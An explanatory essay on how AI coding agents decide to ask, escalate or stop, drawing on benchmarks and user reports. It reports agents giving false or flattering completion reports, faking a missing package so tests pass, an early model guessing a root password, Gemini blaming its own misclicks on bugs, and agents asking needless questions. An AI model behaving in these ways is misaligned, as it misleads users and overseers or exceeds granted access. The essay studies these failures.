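To check the last condition, CONTRA writes two plausible answers to the question, generates three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. The question passes if at least two of the three programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. For example, a requirement might be to sort customers by balance, with no rule for ties. If one answer is "alphabetically" and the other is "newest first", the two groups will produce different lists for customers with equal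 balances. For a question about what to name an internal variable, both groups would produce identical results, so CONTRA would drop the question and spare the person from answering it.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. On average, 45% of CONTRA's questions were ones the benchmark lists as necessary, and it asked 38% of the necessary questions. When the researchers simply prompted the models to ask or write code, the averages were 42% and 19%. With this simple prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were necessary, but it asked only 15% of the necessary ones.

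Without the check for questions that the requirement already answers, GPT-5-mini's precision fell from 36% to 26%. Removing the program comparison step lowered precision to 28%, but the model found more of the necessary questions (39% instead of 35%).

In a comparison that used the same small model throughout, CONTRA asked 21% of the necessary questions, Claude Code 6% and OpenHands, another coding harness, 8%. On the complete tasks, where no question was necessary, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked something 5% of the time and OpenHands 32.5%. HiL-Bench lacks this check for needless questions. The results show that an agent can ask more useful questions without interrupting people more often when their instructions are already clear.

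Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests, compared with 62.5% for the simple prompt. An agent that skipped 85% of the necessary questions did nearly as well, so many of its guesses must have been right or made no difference to the tests. The HiL-Bench annotators excluded gaps that an agent could easily guess, which may be why missed questions hurt results so much more there.

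Fang and colleagues also built a version for Claude Code that reports the agent's decisions afterwards instead of asking beforehand. On 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions it listed were missing from the agent's own account of its work. In one demonstration, a developer asked for support for the Brotli compression format. The agent added it without mentioning that it wouldn't work with some older versions of a library, which the project still allowed. A report like this lets the user correct wrong guesses before other code depends on them, but it doesn't help with actions that the user can't reverse.

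Agents have more to ask about in larger projects. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could inspect the starting materials and question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software without further contact. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67% of its projects.

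For two of the smaller models, Li and colleagues varied how much the agent could learn about the client's requirements:

| Model | No contact with the client | Could ask questions | Had the full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot in SWE-Clar, but the agents stopped too soon. In typical conversations, the nine models stopped asking when only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed, although they could have asked more. SWE-Clar doesn't penalize redundant questions, so it doesn't show how many the client received.

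Both smaller models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, much like an agent that learns a new fact but keeps a plan based on the old one. This is consistent with the HiL-Bench finding that agents discover most gaps only after they start work, because the SWE-Clar agents could explore the files before they asked anything. These models did best when they explored the files first, then asked questions, then wrote the code. A stronger model might cope better with answers that arrive halfway through.

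### A credential the agent can read but was not given

When the billing agent has no test key, it might find the company's live key. Even though it could use that key, it should ask a person for what it needs, which is probably a test key. Being able to open a file doesn't mean that the key's owner has agreed to let the agent make payments.

Agents sometimes act on their own when the user would rather be asked. The Opus 4.8 system card reports that an early version of the model once tried to guess a computer's root password, which would have given it full control of the machine.

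The agent doesn't need to ask before using a test key that the user has saved in the project's settings and told it to use. The right choice is less clear if the key is in the settings but nobody has mentioned it. Its location suggests that it is meant for the project, so if it is plainly a test key, the agent can reasonably use it for tests. If it might be a live key, the agent should ask, because a mistake could charge real customers.

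### A preference it could infer from old commits

Suppose the agent is adding a line to the invoices and needs to choose a date format. Every commit (a saved change in the project's Git history) to the invoices in the past two years uses the form "5 December 2026". The company might have changed the format without telling anyone, but if the chance of that is 5% and the repair takes 10 minutes, following the old commits adds an average of half a minute of repair time. The agent should use the same form and mention it in its final message.

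Old commits are weaker evidence if they conflict, or if they show one developer's habit rather than a decision. A team may also have adopted a new convention that most of the code doesn't follow yet, as with the instruction files that Xu and Wu tested. Some choices are too important to infer. If old commits added code that deletes customer records after 30 days, the agent shouldn't assume the same rule applies to a new set of records.

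Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in shopping tasks. Their agent reviewed its questions and dropped those it could answer itself, but it sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the shopper's preferences. As a result, it learned fewer of the shopper's requirements than an agent without the review. Requiring a specific reason for each dropped question recovered about half of the loss and improved the task score by 5.2 points on three models. A coding agent could similarly skip a question about a choice only if it can point to a commit or message in which somebody made that choice.

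If the agent must ask, it can save the answer for later tasks. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents ask about preferences that will matter again. It warns that an agent rewarded for this could ask intrusive questions or keep more personal information than the user expects. A saved preference can also become outdated, so the user needs a way to change it.

### A test that costs money to run

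Suppose the agent wants to check that the billing service can handle the end-of-month rush, using rented servers that cost $40 per test. It can start the test with one command, but whether it may depends on what the user has agreed to spend, and a general instruction to "test everything" doesn't settle that.

Asking also costs money. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, a 10-minute interruption costs $10. Asking separately about each of a series of $2 tests makes little sense, since each question would cost five times as much as the test. But an agent that never asks could run a $40 test after every edit and cost the user hundreds of dollars.

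The agent can avoid both problems by asking once about a budget. It could first run the free tests on its own machine, fix whatever they reveal, and then ask whether it may spend up to $200 on load tests for this job. If the user agrees, the agent can run five tests without asking again. It would need to ask before running a sixth, even if it is almost certain that the user would say yes.

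## False blockers, real blockers and when to hand over

The billing agent's call to the staging server failed while the server was restarting. The agent reported that staging was down and ended its turn. This mistake can do more harm than a needless question, because the agent stops working and a user who believes the report may spend the morning looking for a fault that has already cleared.

A false blocker is a reported blocker that doesn't exist or that the agent could have removed within its permissions. A crashed server that the agent has no permission to restart is a real blocker, because only outside help can remove it.

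Escalation means handing a problem to a person, with or without ending the run. It is a premature handoff if the agent escalates before gathering enough evidence or trying reasonable recovery steps. The opposite error, over-persistence, is continuing after the evidence shows that the agent can't make progress without outside help.

### Degrees of falsehood

Most false blockers contain some truth. The table starts with the reports that contain the most.

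| Error | Example from the billing project | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A partial limit reported as total | The agent can't read the payment tests and reports that it can't work on payments, although it can still edit the code | Trying the rest of the task |
| A temporary fault reported as permanent | The staging server is restarting and the agent reports that it is down | Calling it again a minute later |
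| The agent's own mistake reported as a system bug | The agent runs the tests from the wrong folder and reports that the test suite is broken | Rereading its own command |
| An obstacle the agent never tested | The notes list the test key as missing, so the agent reports that payments are blocked | Looking in the settings |

Retrying helps only with a temporary fault. If the agent keeps running the tests from the wrong folder, it will get the same error every time, which will make its own mistake look like a permanent fault. A real blocker can also stop applying, as the missing key did.

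### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies each operate a computer and pursue broad goals together, mostly without human help. One model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has often reported its own mistakes as system bugs.

In a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini reported that a shop's "Publish" button didn't respond, that it couldn't open its home folder, and that its terminal and browser had broken. AI Digest staff added corrections to Gemini's later account of the contest, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. They wrote that most of the "bugs" were misclicks or wrongly completed forms, although the terminal did have a real fault at one point. Gemini had also emailed the help desk and then ignored the reply.

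In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week in which Gemini led the other agents in documenting 26 bugs. The Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. On the last day of a later chess tournament, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk. Staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds, but Gemini withdrew from the tournament.

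By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was reporting that a hostile party had blocked its network. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the other agents persuaded it to run curl, a command that fetches a web page, and to simulate installing some software. Both worked. The same afternoon, Gemini retracted the claim and installed the program it needed. The retraction didn't last, according to AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The profile adds that some of the model's difficulties with typing and browsing were real, but that it blamed its tools before checking.

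False blockers can also spread. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that other agents stopped attempting tasks because they had accepted that the environment was broken. Similarly, if one coding agent wrote "staging doesn't work" in shared notes, the others could skip the staging tests.

These cases involve one older model using a desktop, where it can misclick, which an agent typing commands can't do. The observers are enthusiasts who call their account "far from a rigorous or scientific document". Language models wrote the summaries of the June episode and of Gemini's history. The cases show what false blockers look like, but not how often coding agents report them.

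### Putting agents at an impasse

In *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues presented ImpasseBench, which tests whether coding agents stop at the right time. They took 102 solvable bug-repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault. The agent had 80 steps, in which it could run commands, edit files and declare the task complete. Its commands ran in a sandbox, isolated from other systems.

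| Group | Conditions | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; source code the agent can't read; source code it can't change; a missing package it can't install; sandbox lost early in the task | Try reasonable repairs, then report what help is needed |
| Limits on checking | Tests the agent can't read; a damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the useful changes and say what remains unchecked |
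| Temporary faults | One failed Git command; two failed calls to the sandbox | Retry and continue |
| Mismatched task | The bug is already gone | Check, then report this without changing the code |

An agent will fail the tasks with temporary faults if it escalates at the first error, and those with persistent barriers if it never stops trying. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an escalation tool, and also attempted each task with no fault, for a total of 19,371 valid runs.

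To separate reasonable effort from over-persistence, the researchers defined the step at which an agent had sufficient evidence, called *t\**. For most faults, this is the first step by which all of the following have happened:

- The expected failure has occurred *k* times in a row.
- Some output has shown the cause.
- If a package is missing, an attempt to install or download it has failed.

For a read-only file system, *k* is 1, because the error message includes the cause. For a source file that the agent can't change, the agent needs a refused edit and either a refused attempt to change the file's permissions or evidence that the administrator owns the file. For a lost sandbox, *k* is 3, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

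The threshold of three suits a fault whose duration the researchers chose. A real staging server might take a minute to restart, and an agent could make three failed calls in the first ten seconds. The agent therefore has to space out its retries as well as count them. Reaching *t\** also doesn't prove that every possible repair would fail, so some later calls may have been reasonable attempts.

### Enough evidence, but no stop

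Without the escalation tool, agents facing persistent barriers reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of *t\**, and 34.0% used the whole budget. The agents could have stopped honestly by declaring the task complete and marking the result as unverified.

The escalation tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the problem and the help needed. Agents were told to use it for lasting infrastructure problems they couldn't fix. With the tool, the average number of calls after *t\** fell to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%. Agents reached *t\** no sooner than before, so the drop came from what they did afterwards. Some agents that kept going also tried workarounds they should not have used, and this happened much less often with the tool.

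The table gives each model's results on the persistent barriers. The first two columns show results without the tool and, in brackets, the change after adding it. A ticket is sufficient if the recipient could act on it without further explanation.

| Model | Calls after *t\** | Used up the budget (%) | Filed a ticket (%) | Tickets that were sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 (−45.0) | 87.1 (−73.3) | 82.0 | 52.7 |
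| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 (−30.4) | 90.4 (−64.6) | 68.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 (−30.4) | 48.8 (−36.6) | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 (−42.4) | 40.5 (−40.0) | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 (−4.2) | 0.6 (−0.2) | 49.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 (−0.9) | 0.6 (−0.6) | 19.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 (−6.8) | 0.0 (0.0) | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 (−8.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 93.7 | 92.1 |

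The overall averages combine two different groups. Four models made 56 to 68 more calls after they had enough evidence, and the other four made 10 to 22. Skill at repairing bugs doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.6% of the tasks with no fault but often ran out of steps, while Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43.1% and almost never ran out. The two GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own, so not all coding agents severely over-persist. The study left out the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

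The tool made little difference when the bug was already gone. Agents responded appropriately in 10.7% of these runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. They needed to notice that there was nothing to fix, and being able to call for help doesn't make that easier.

### Ten premature handoffs

The tool also led some agents to give up too soon. When the sandbox rejected two calls and then recovered, agents in ten of the 816 runs with the tool handed over before producing any code. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi K2.5.

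In all ten runs, the first call to fail was to the file editor. Terra escalated in 9 of the 15 runs in which the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 in which a shell command did. In another 14 runs by the same two models, the editor failed first but the agent kept working. Ten of those agents changed the code with shell commands and never went back to the editor. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. The agents that escalated mistook a temporary failure for a lasting one and overlooked another way to edit the code.

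On the two temporary faults, Terra made the repair in 143 of 204 runs (70.1%) without the tool and 130 of 204 (63.7%) with it. The nine handoffs can't account for the whole drop, because five of the lost repairs came from tasks with a temporary Git fault, where the researchers report no premature handoffs. Part of the drop is probably due to chance.

Across all the persistent barriers, the tool reduced the number of runs that used up the budget from 1,454 to 285. That benefit outweighs ten premature handoffs, but a team whose servers often restart and seldom fail permanently would see a smaller reduction and more premature handoffs.

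### A monitor that connects the clues

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in fewer than a fifth of the runs that called for one, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. The monitor uses fixed rules to detect related failures, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same administrator-owned file. It then sends the agent a message that lists these results, prompts it to consider what work is still possible, and includes a ticket template with the errors and attempted commands filled in. The agent can still choose to continue.

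The researchers compared the model with and without the monitor on 102 new tasks. Both versions had the escalation tool. If the agent escalated, a script repaired the environment and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. On five kinds of persistent barrier, the monitor raised the share of runs in which the agent escalated from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a working repair from 7.6% to 21.8%.

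Most of the gain came from cases with source files the agent couldn't change, where repairs rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. When the sandbox was lost, repairs fell from 32 to 26. The monitor sent no reminders in those cases because repeated connection errors look the same whether a failure is lasting or temporary.

On 149 tasks with no fault, the model solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor never sent a reminder on these tasks, so it probably didn't cause the difference. But the result was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

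In a later version, the harness also retried certain failed calls up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The temporary sandbox fault cleared in all 102 runs, but it had also cleared in all 102 runs without automatic retries, because the agent made further calls itself.

### What the next person needs to know

An agent can be right to escalate and still leave out information the recipient needs. GPT-5.6 Terra graded 3,149 tickets from the persistent barriers without knowing which model had written them, and judged 74.1% sufficient. Nearly all the tickets fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's own progress.

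Terra gave its own tickets the highest score, 92.1%. Even with the models' names hidden, Terra could have favored its own style, and the researchers didn't compare its grades with human grades. The finding about missing progress is probably more reliable than the ranking, because it held to some degree for every model.

In the billing project, the ticket "Staging is down, please restart it" gives only the problem and the request. To make it useful, the agent would also need to report that the server had refused twelve calls over an hour, that the invoice changes were saved and had passed the local tests, that the payment tests hadn't run, and that work could resume once the server responded. The user could then restart the server or finish the job without reading the whole session.

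### Tasks that were impossible from the start

Some tasks can be recognised as impossible before work begins because the agent lacks a tool it needs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, a method for building such tasks. Three models first attempted ordinary tasks, such as looking up information or changing an airline booking, with a fixed set of tools. The researchers then removed the tools that appeared in every successful solution to a task.

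This produced 1,036 tasks. Human annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. In most of the known errors, another remaining tool could do the same job.

The researchers told nine models to assess each task before starting and to answer "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing. The models wrongly continued in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases, averaged over the four task sources. When they continued and failed, they used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as when they stopped. GPT-5.5, for example, used about 6,000 tokens instead of 1,300.

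The researchers examined 100 answers that they had counted as correct despite the missing tools. In 91 of them, the model had answered directly without using any of the required tools, and it may have remembered the answer from its training. Continuing this way still broke the instructions, but it is a different problem from an agent that keeps trying to edit a file it can't change.

Having one model plan the task and another carry it out reduced wrong continuations to between 2.6% and 19.6%, depending on the pair. But the researchers tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that always answered "STOP" would have scored 0%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pairs would also refuse work they could do.

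Agents can also hide a real blocker. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. With no safeguards, two models each made the tests pass in all 16 of their runs, typically by writing a fake version of the package. Providing an escalation tool alone changed nothing, because neither model used it. After the study added a direct rule against replacements and ended the run when the agent escalated, none of the 32 runs produced a fake. An agent that can make a task look finished may need a clear prohibition as well as a way to ask for help.

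No agent escalated on Matter's control project, which was possible to set up. This is some evidence that the safeguards don't cause false alarms, but the project was small and the agents already managed it without the safeguards.

### Why tests and users disagree

These controlled tests find agents persisting too long far more often than handing over too early, but users complain of both. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 mentions both stopping early and repeating requests that a server had refused. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro's Poor Tool Application and Reliability Issues in Cursor*, a post on a code editor's forum, one user complains that the agent kept repeating failed tool calls and asked the user to do its tasks by hand.

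The choice of tasks could explain the difference, because a task with a real blocker can show an agent over-persisting but not reporting a false blocker. Six of the twelve ImpasseBench conditions need outside help, and only two clear on retry. All of FeasiGen's constructed tasks are meant to be impossible, and HiL-Bench removed information that only a person could supply. Researchers choose such tasks to test whether agents recognise a real problem, but this leaves few chances to observe false alarms.

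A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent over-persists on 30% of the real blockers it meets and reports a false blocker on 5% of tasks that have no real one:

| | Tasks with a real blocker | Runs with over-persistence | Runs with a false blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 100 tasks | 90 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 100 tasks in ordinary work | 2 | 0.6 | 4.9 |

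The same agent seems far too persistent in the test and too quick to give up at work. False blockers outnumber cases of over-persistence whenever (1 − *b*) × *s* is greater than *b* × *c*, where *b* is the share of tasks with a real blocker, *c* is how often the agent wrongly continues on those tasks, and *s* is how often it wrongly stops on the rest.

The temporary faults in ImpasseBench also lasted only one or two calls, so an agent could usually get past them by trying something else. A server that fails intermittently for ten minutes would be a harder test. The tasks included no notes from earlier sessions or unconfirmed bug reports from other agents, both of which can create false blockers.

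Even some studies of useful escalation have this gap. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, reports that 99.4% of agents' reports about faulty tests were accurate. But agents had the reporting tool only for problems whose tests had a known fault, so the figure doesn't show how often they would report a fault in tests that worked.

The difference in tasks may not be the whole explanation. In the monitor experiment, neither version of the agent escalated on any of the 149 tasks without a fault. That is evidence against frequent false alarms, but it comes from one model that rarely escalates anyway. Users may also notice one error more than the other, because an agent that stops with a question is easy to notice, while one that wastes forty calls before finding a solution may just look slow.

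Other studies of solvable tasks do find agents stopping too soon, though mostly because they think they have finished. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Agents can also stop late. In *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35 to 60% of steps, depending on the setup, came after the first correct repair, and later edits sometimes broke it.

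A fairer test would give each agent two nearly identical tasks, one it should complete and one it should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs covering several kinds of office and online work. An agent must get both tasks in a pair right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. For the billing agent, a pair could involve two staging servers that return the same error on the first call, where one is restarting and the other will stay down until someone repairs it.

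## Why agents stop early and hand work back

The billing agent mistakenly believed that staging was down, so it reported the outage and ended its turn. But agents also stop early when nothing is blocking their work, and sometimes they list what they left undone.

### How unfinished work ends

The best data come from *Multi-step SWE*, which tested nine recent models on 69 long programming tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. One step might be to move an interpreter from one version of a programming language to the next. The agent gets two to four hours per step, and a timer in its workspace shows how much time is left. Tests then grade the result, and most of them are hidden from the agent.

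Few failures came from running out of time. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24 to 37% of its time budget, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran out of time more often, in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label the agents' final messages from 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had done the work or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent gave the time budget as a reason in only 3% of failed steps, and the remaining 19% ended without a final report.

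An agent may report complete work because it has not detected a fault. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. The public tests included 2 cases of that kind, and the hidden tests included 22. An agent that lists a missing feature and stops with an hour left is harder to explain, because it has identified the gap and has time to work on it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 still stopped with work unfinished, but they disclosed it more often, listing gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

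Agents stop early in other kinds of work too. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents pursue a patient's case through a simulated health system, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task that qwen3.7-max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and its final message ended with "Ready for your next instruction."

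### Greenblatt's observations

Ryan Greenblatt, who runs agents on large projects with little supervision, describes similar behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the agent described the leftover code as a deliberate "additive approach", but when Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not.

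Agents also gave poor reasons for stopping. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they replied that the work was for the future, or that they had "time constraints" when there were none. Greenblatt then set up the harness so that an agent could exit only by stating that it had finished the task and worked through a checklist. Some agents made this statement falsely. Others reported that a difficult result was impossible when it probably wasn't.

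These are one person's impressions of two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt also chose unusually large tasks whose results were hard to check, and expected far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The *Multi-step SWE* results, published seven months later, show that newer models still stop with known gaps in their work, even on tasks with clear tests.

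Some users of the same models disagree and describe agents that are too eager to continue. One told an agent running Opus 4.6 that they were busy and had to go, and the agent took this as permission to rerun an experiment. Another commenter blames early stopping on training tasks that check only part of the requested work, but had only heard this from others. A third suggests that models learned from ordinary text that stories and projects end. None of these replies includes measurements, but the reports of eager agents are a reason not to treat early stopping as a fixed trait of a model.

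### Stops that may need no special cause

An agent may stop because it can't see what to do next. *BABA-Bench* ran three diagnostic experiments on two models and concluded that agents failed to finish mainly because they didn't find the route to a solution. A more persistent agent with the same abilities might have used up its remaining actions without finishing.

Occasional bad judgement could also cause many early stops, because one wrong decision to stop ends the run, while a wrong decision to continue usually wastes a few minutes. If an agent considers stopping at 100 points in a long job and has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each, it will stop early in about 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

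Greenblatt's agents tended to skip the harder parts of the work and to stop late in a long session. Random errors would be spread evenly, so this pattern suggests something more systematic. The table lists five possible causes.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards brevity or low cost | Agents skip work that adds little to a training score | Inference from how developers train models |
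| Training rewards caution and deference | Agents stop to ask, especially before actions that are hard to undo | Inference from agents' behaviour and users' complaints |
| Agents misjudge their own abilities | Agents claim success too soon, or decline work they could do | Experiments on confidence and tool use, but not on handing work back |
| Agents avoid filling the context window | Agents hurry near the limit they believe they have | Developers' reports, including one informal intervention |
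| Agents overestimate the remaining work | Agents stop more often when their estimates are longer | Experiments on the estimates, but not on whether they cause stops |

### Training that rewards short, cheap work

If the score in reinforcement learning includes a penalty for length, time or cost, the model may learn to stop once further work no longer pays. For a task that scores 1 point when it passes, continuing pays only if

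increase in the chance of passing > penalty per token × extra tokens

Suppose a pass earns 1 point in training, the penalty is 0.01 points per 10,000 tokens, and the agent is 80% likely to pass if it stops now. Another 100,000 tokens would raise that to 85%. The extra work would add 0.05 points on average but incur a penalty of 0.10, so training favours stopping. A company about to invoice thousands of customers would pay for those tokens, but the agent may have learned to stop early because that suited its training tasks.

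Incomplete grading would have a similar effect. If a training task asks for ten changes but the tests check only six, an agent that skips the other four gets the same score with less work. Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks taught models to leave out the parts most likely to fail visibly without reporting the omission.

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) cites two researchers who give economic reasons for models doing too little. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, describes two opposing pressures. Models learned to write at length because people who graded their answers preferred longer ones. Long answers are expensive, so developers then rewarded concision, and if they push this too far, models do less than users asked for. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, says developers train models to get by with little computing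 power "for obvious economic reasons".

Both are informed opinions from interviews, not research findings. Nolan also reports that Anthropic, responding to an audit of Claude Code sessions in spring 2026, attributed the tool's "laziness" partly to an attempt to make the model more concise. That comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the behaviour got worse after the company made a change. But Anthropic blamed several changes, and Nolan doesn't specify whether this one was to training or to the instructions in the harness.

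A general habit of saving effort does not easily explain why some agents do far too much, such as the ImpasseBench models that kept trying long after they had enough evidence to stop. A length penalty may instead teach a model to stop only in situations where training rewarded stopping, and few training tasks may have a read-only file system. This explanation is hard to test without knowing what the developers rewarded. The clearest test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the length penalty and give both the same long jobs, which none of the studies here did.

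### Training that rewards caution and deference

Developers also train agents not to delete files, change tests or spend money without permission. A model could learn this too broadly and seek approval for harmless steps. Asking may also have fewer drawbacks in training than in real work, since a simulated user can reply at once and never gets annoyed.

Greenblatt saw some behaviour of this kind. Late in a session, agents often asked for confirmation before doing part of a new task. They were reluctant to remove a dataset that didn't meet the instructions, perhaps because deletion is risky or because removing it would have made their earlier work look worse. The complaints about unneeded questions in the Opus 4.8 system card also fit this explanation. So does a suggested reminder for Claude Fable 5, which jc-aiwiki reproduces in its summary of Anthropic's guide to the model. The reminder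 tells the agent that the user isn't watching and that it can take reversible actions within the original request without asking.

The HiL-Bench training experiment showed that rewards can change how an agent asks for help, but not that they produced the needless questions users complain about.

If developers had made agents timid, the agents should be good at asking when it matters, but most agents tested on HiL-Bench weren't. Opus 4.8 could be reckless as well as overcautious, since an early version tried to guess a root password. A model could have learned to be cautious in a few familiar situations without learning when caution is useful, but this is a much weaker claim than that developers have made agents timid.

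Caution also can't explain why agents in *Multi-step SWE* most often end by reporting that the work is complete. An agent waiting for approval has no reason to report that it has finished. But the agents had nobody to consult, so the benchmark probably understates how often agents hand work back by asking a question.

### Poor knowledge of their own abilities

An agent that doesn't know what it can do might hand over work it could finish, but models usually overestimate their abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident.

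In one experiment, models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve than to those they failed.

The third experiment is closer to a coding agent's work. Ten models worked on 499 real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on problems they would fail, though more slowly than on problems they would solve. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

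Overconfidence can explain why an agent reports success too soon. If it is sure that a repair works, it has no reason to use the time it has left. In an account of building harnesses for long-running apps, Anthropic's engineers reported that agents asked to judge what they had made "tend to respond by confidently praising the work". Asking for proof can prevent such early stops. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a standard controller ended 40 of 66 unfinished runs too early, while one that required evidence of completion ended none.

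### How an overconfident model can ask for help

Some agents hand back tasks they could finish, even though it seems that overconfident agents would almost never do this. Barkan and colleagues' second experiment suggests one explanation.

In one experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in a row and could decline any of them. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The experiment used 512 sequences of nine contracts.

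Every model remained overconfident even after failing about half the time, but some became much more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only a little, yet by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which was roughly the right share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its decisions and made almost no profit. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by choosing better ones.

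The models behaved as if losses mattered more to them than gains. If losing $1 counts twice as much as winning $1, a contract with chance of success *p* is worth accepting only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. Suppose a model's true chance is 50%. If it believes the chance is 70%, it accepts. If a few failures lower its estimate to 65%, it declines, although it is still overconfident. A coding agent could do the same when a mistake seems costly, and hand over a job while overestimating its own ability.

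Confidence and willingness to continue are related but distinct. The models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, and their choices were roughly rational given that confidence. Their choices also depended on how heavily they weighed failure. Declining a contract carried no penalty in this experiment, but a coding agent that hands work back takes up its user's time.

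An overconfident agent can still ask for help if it believes that its work is fine and the environment is broken. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work. When agents did report failure, they usually blamed something outside their control, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it attributed its misclicks to system bugs.

A third possibility is that a model correctly judges what it needs but doesn't act on that judgment. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks, asking them in one test to list the tools they would need without doing the task, and in another to do the task using any tools they chose. Some tasks needed outside information, such as today's weather, while others, such as translating a text, needed no tools.

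On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly answered that it needed none in 94% of cases but worked without them in only 59%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 68% and 33%. GPT-4o, by contrast, correctly answered that it needed no tools in 24% of cases but used none in 46%. On tasks that did need tools, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always identified the right ones but often failed to use them.

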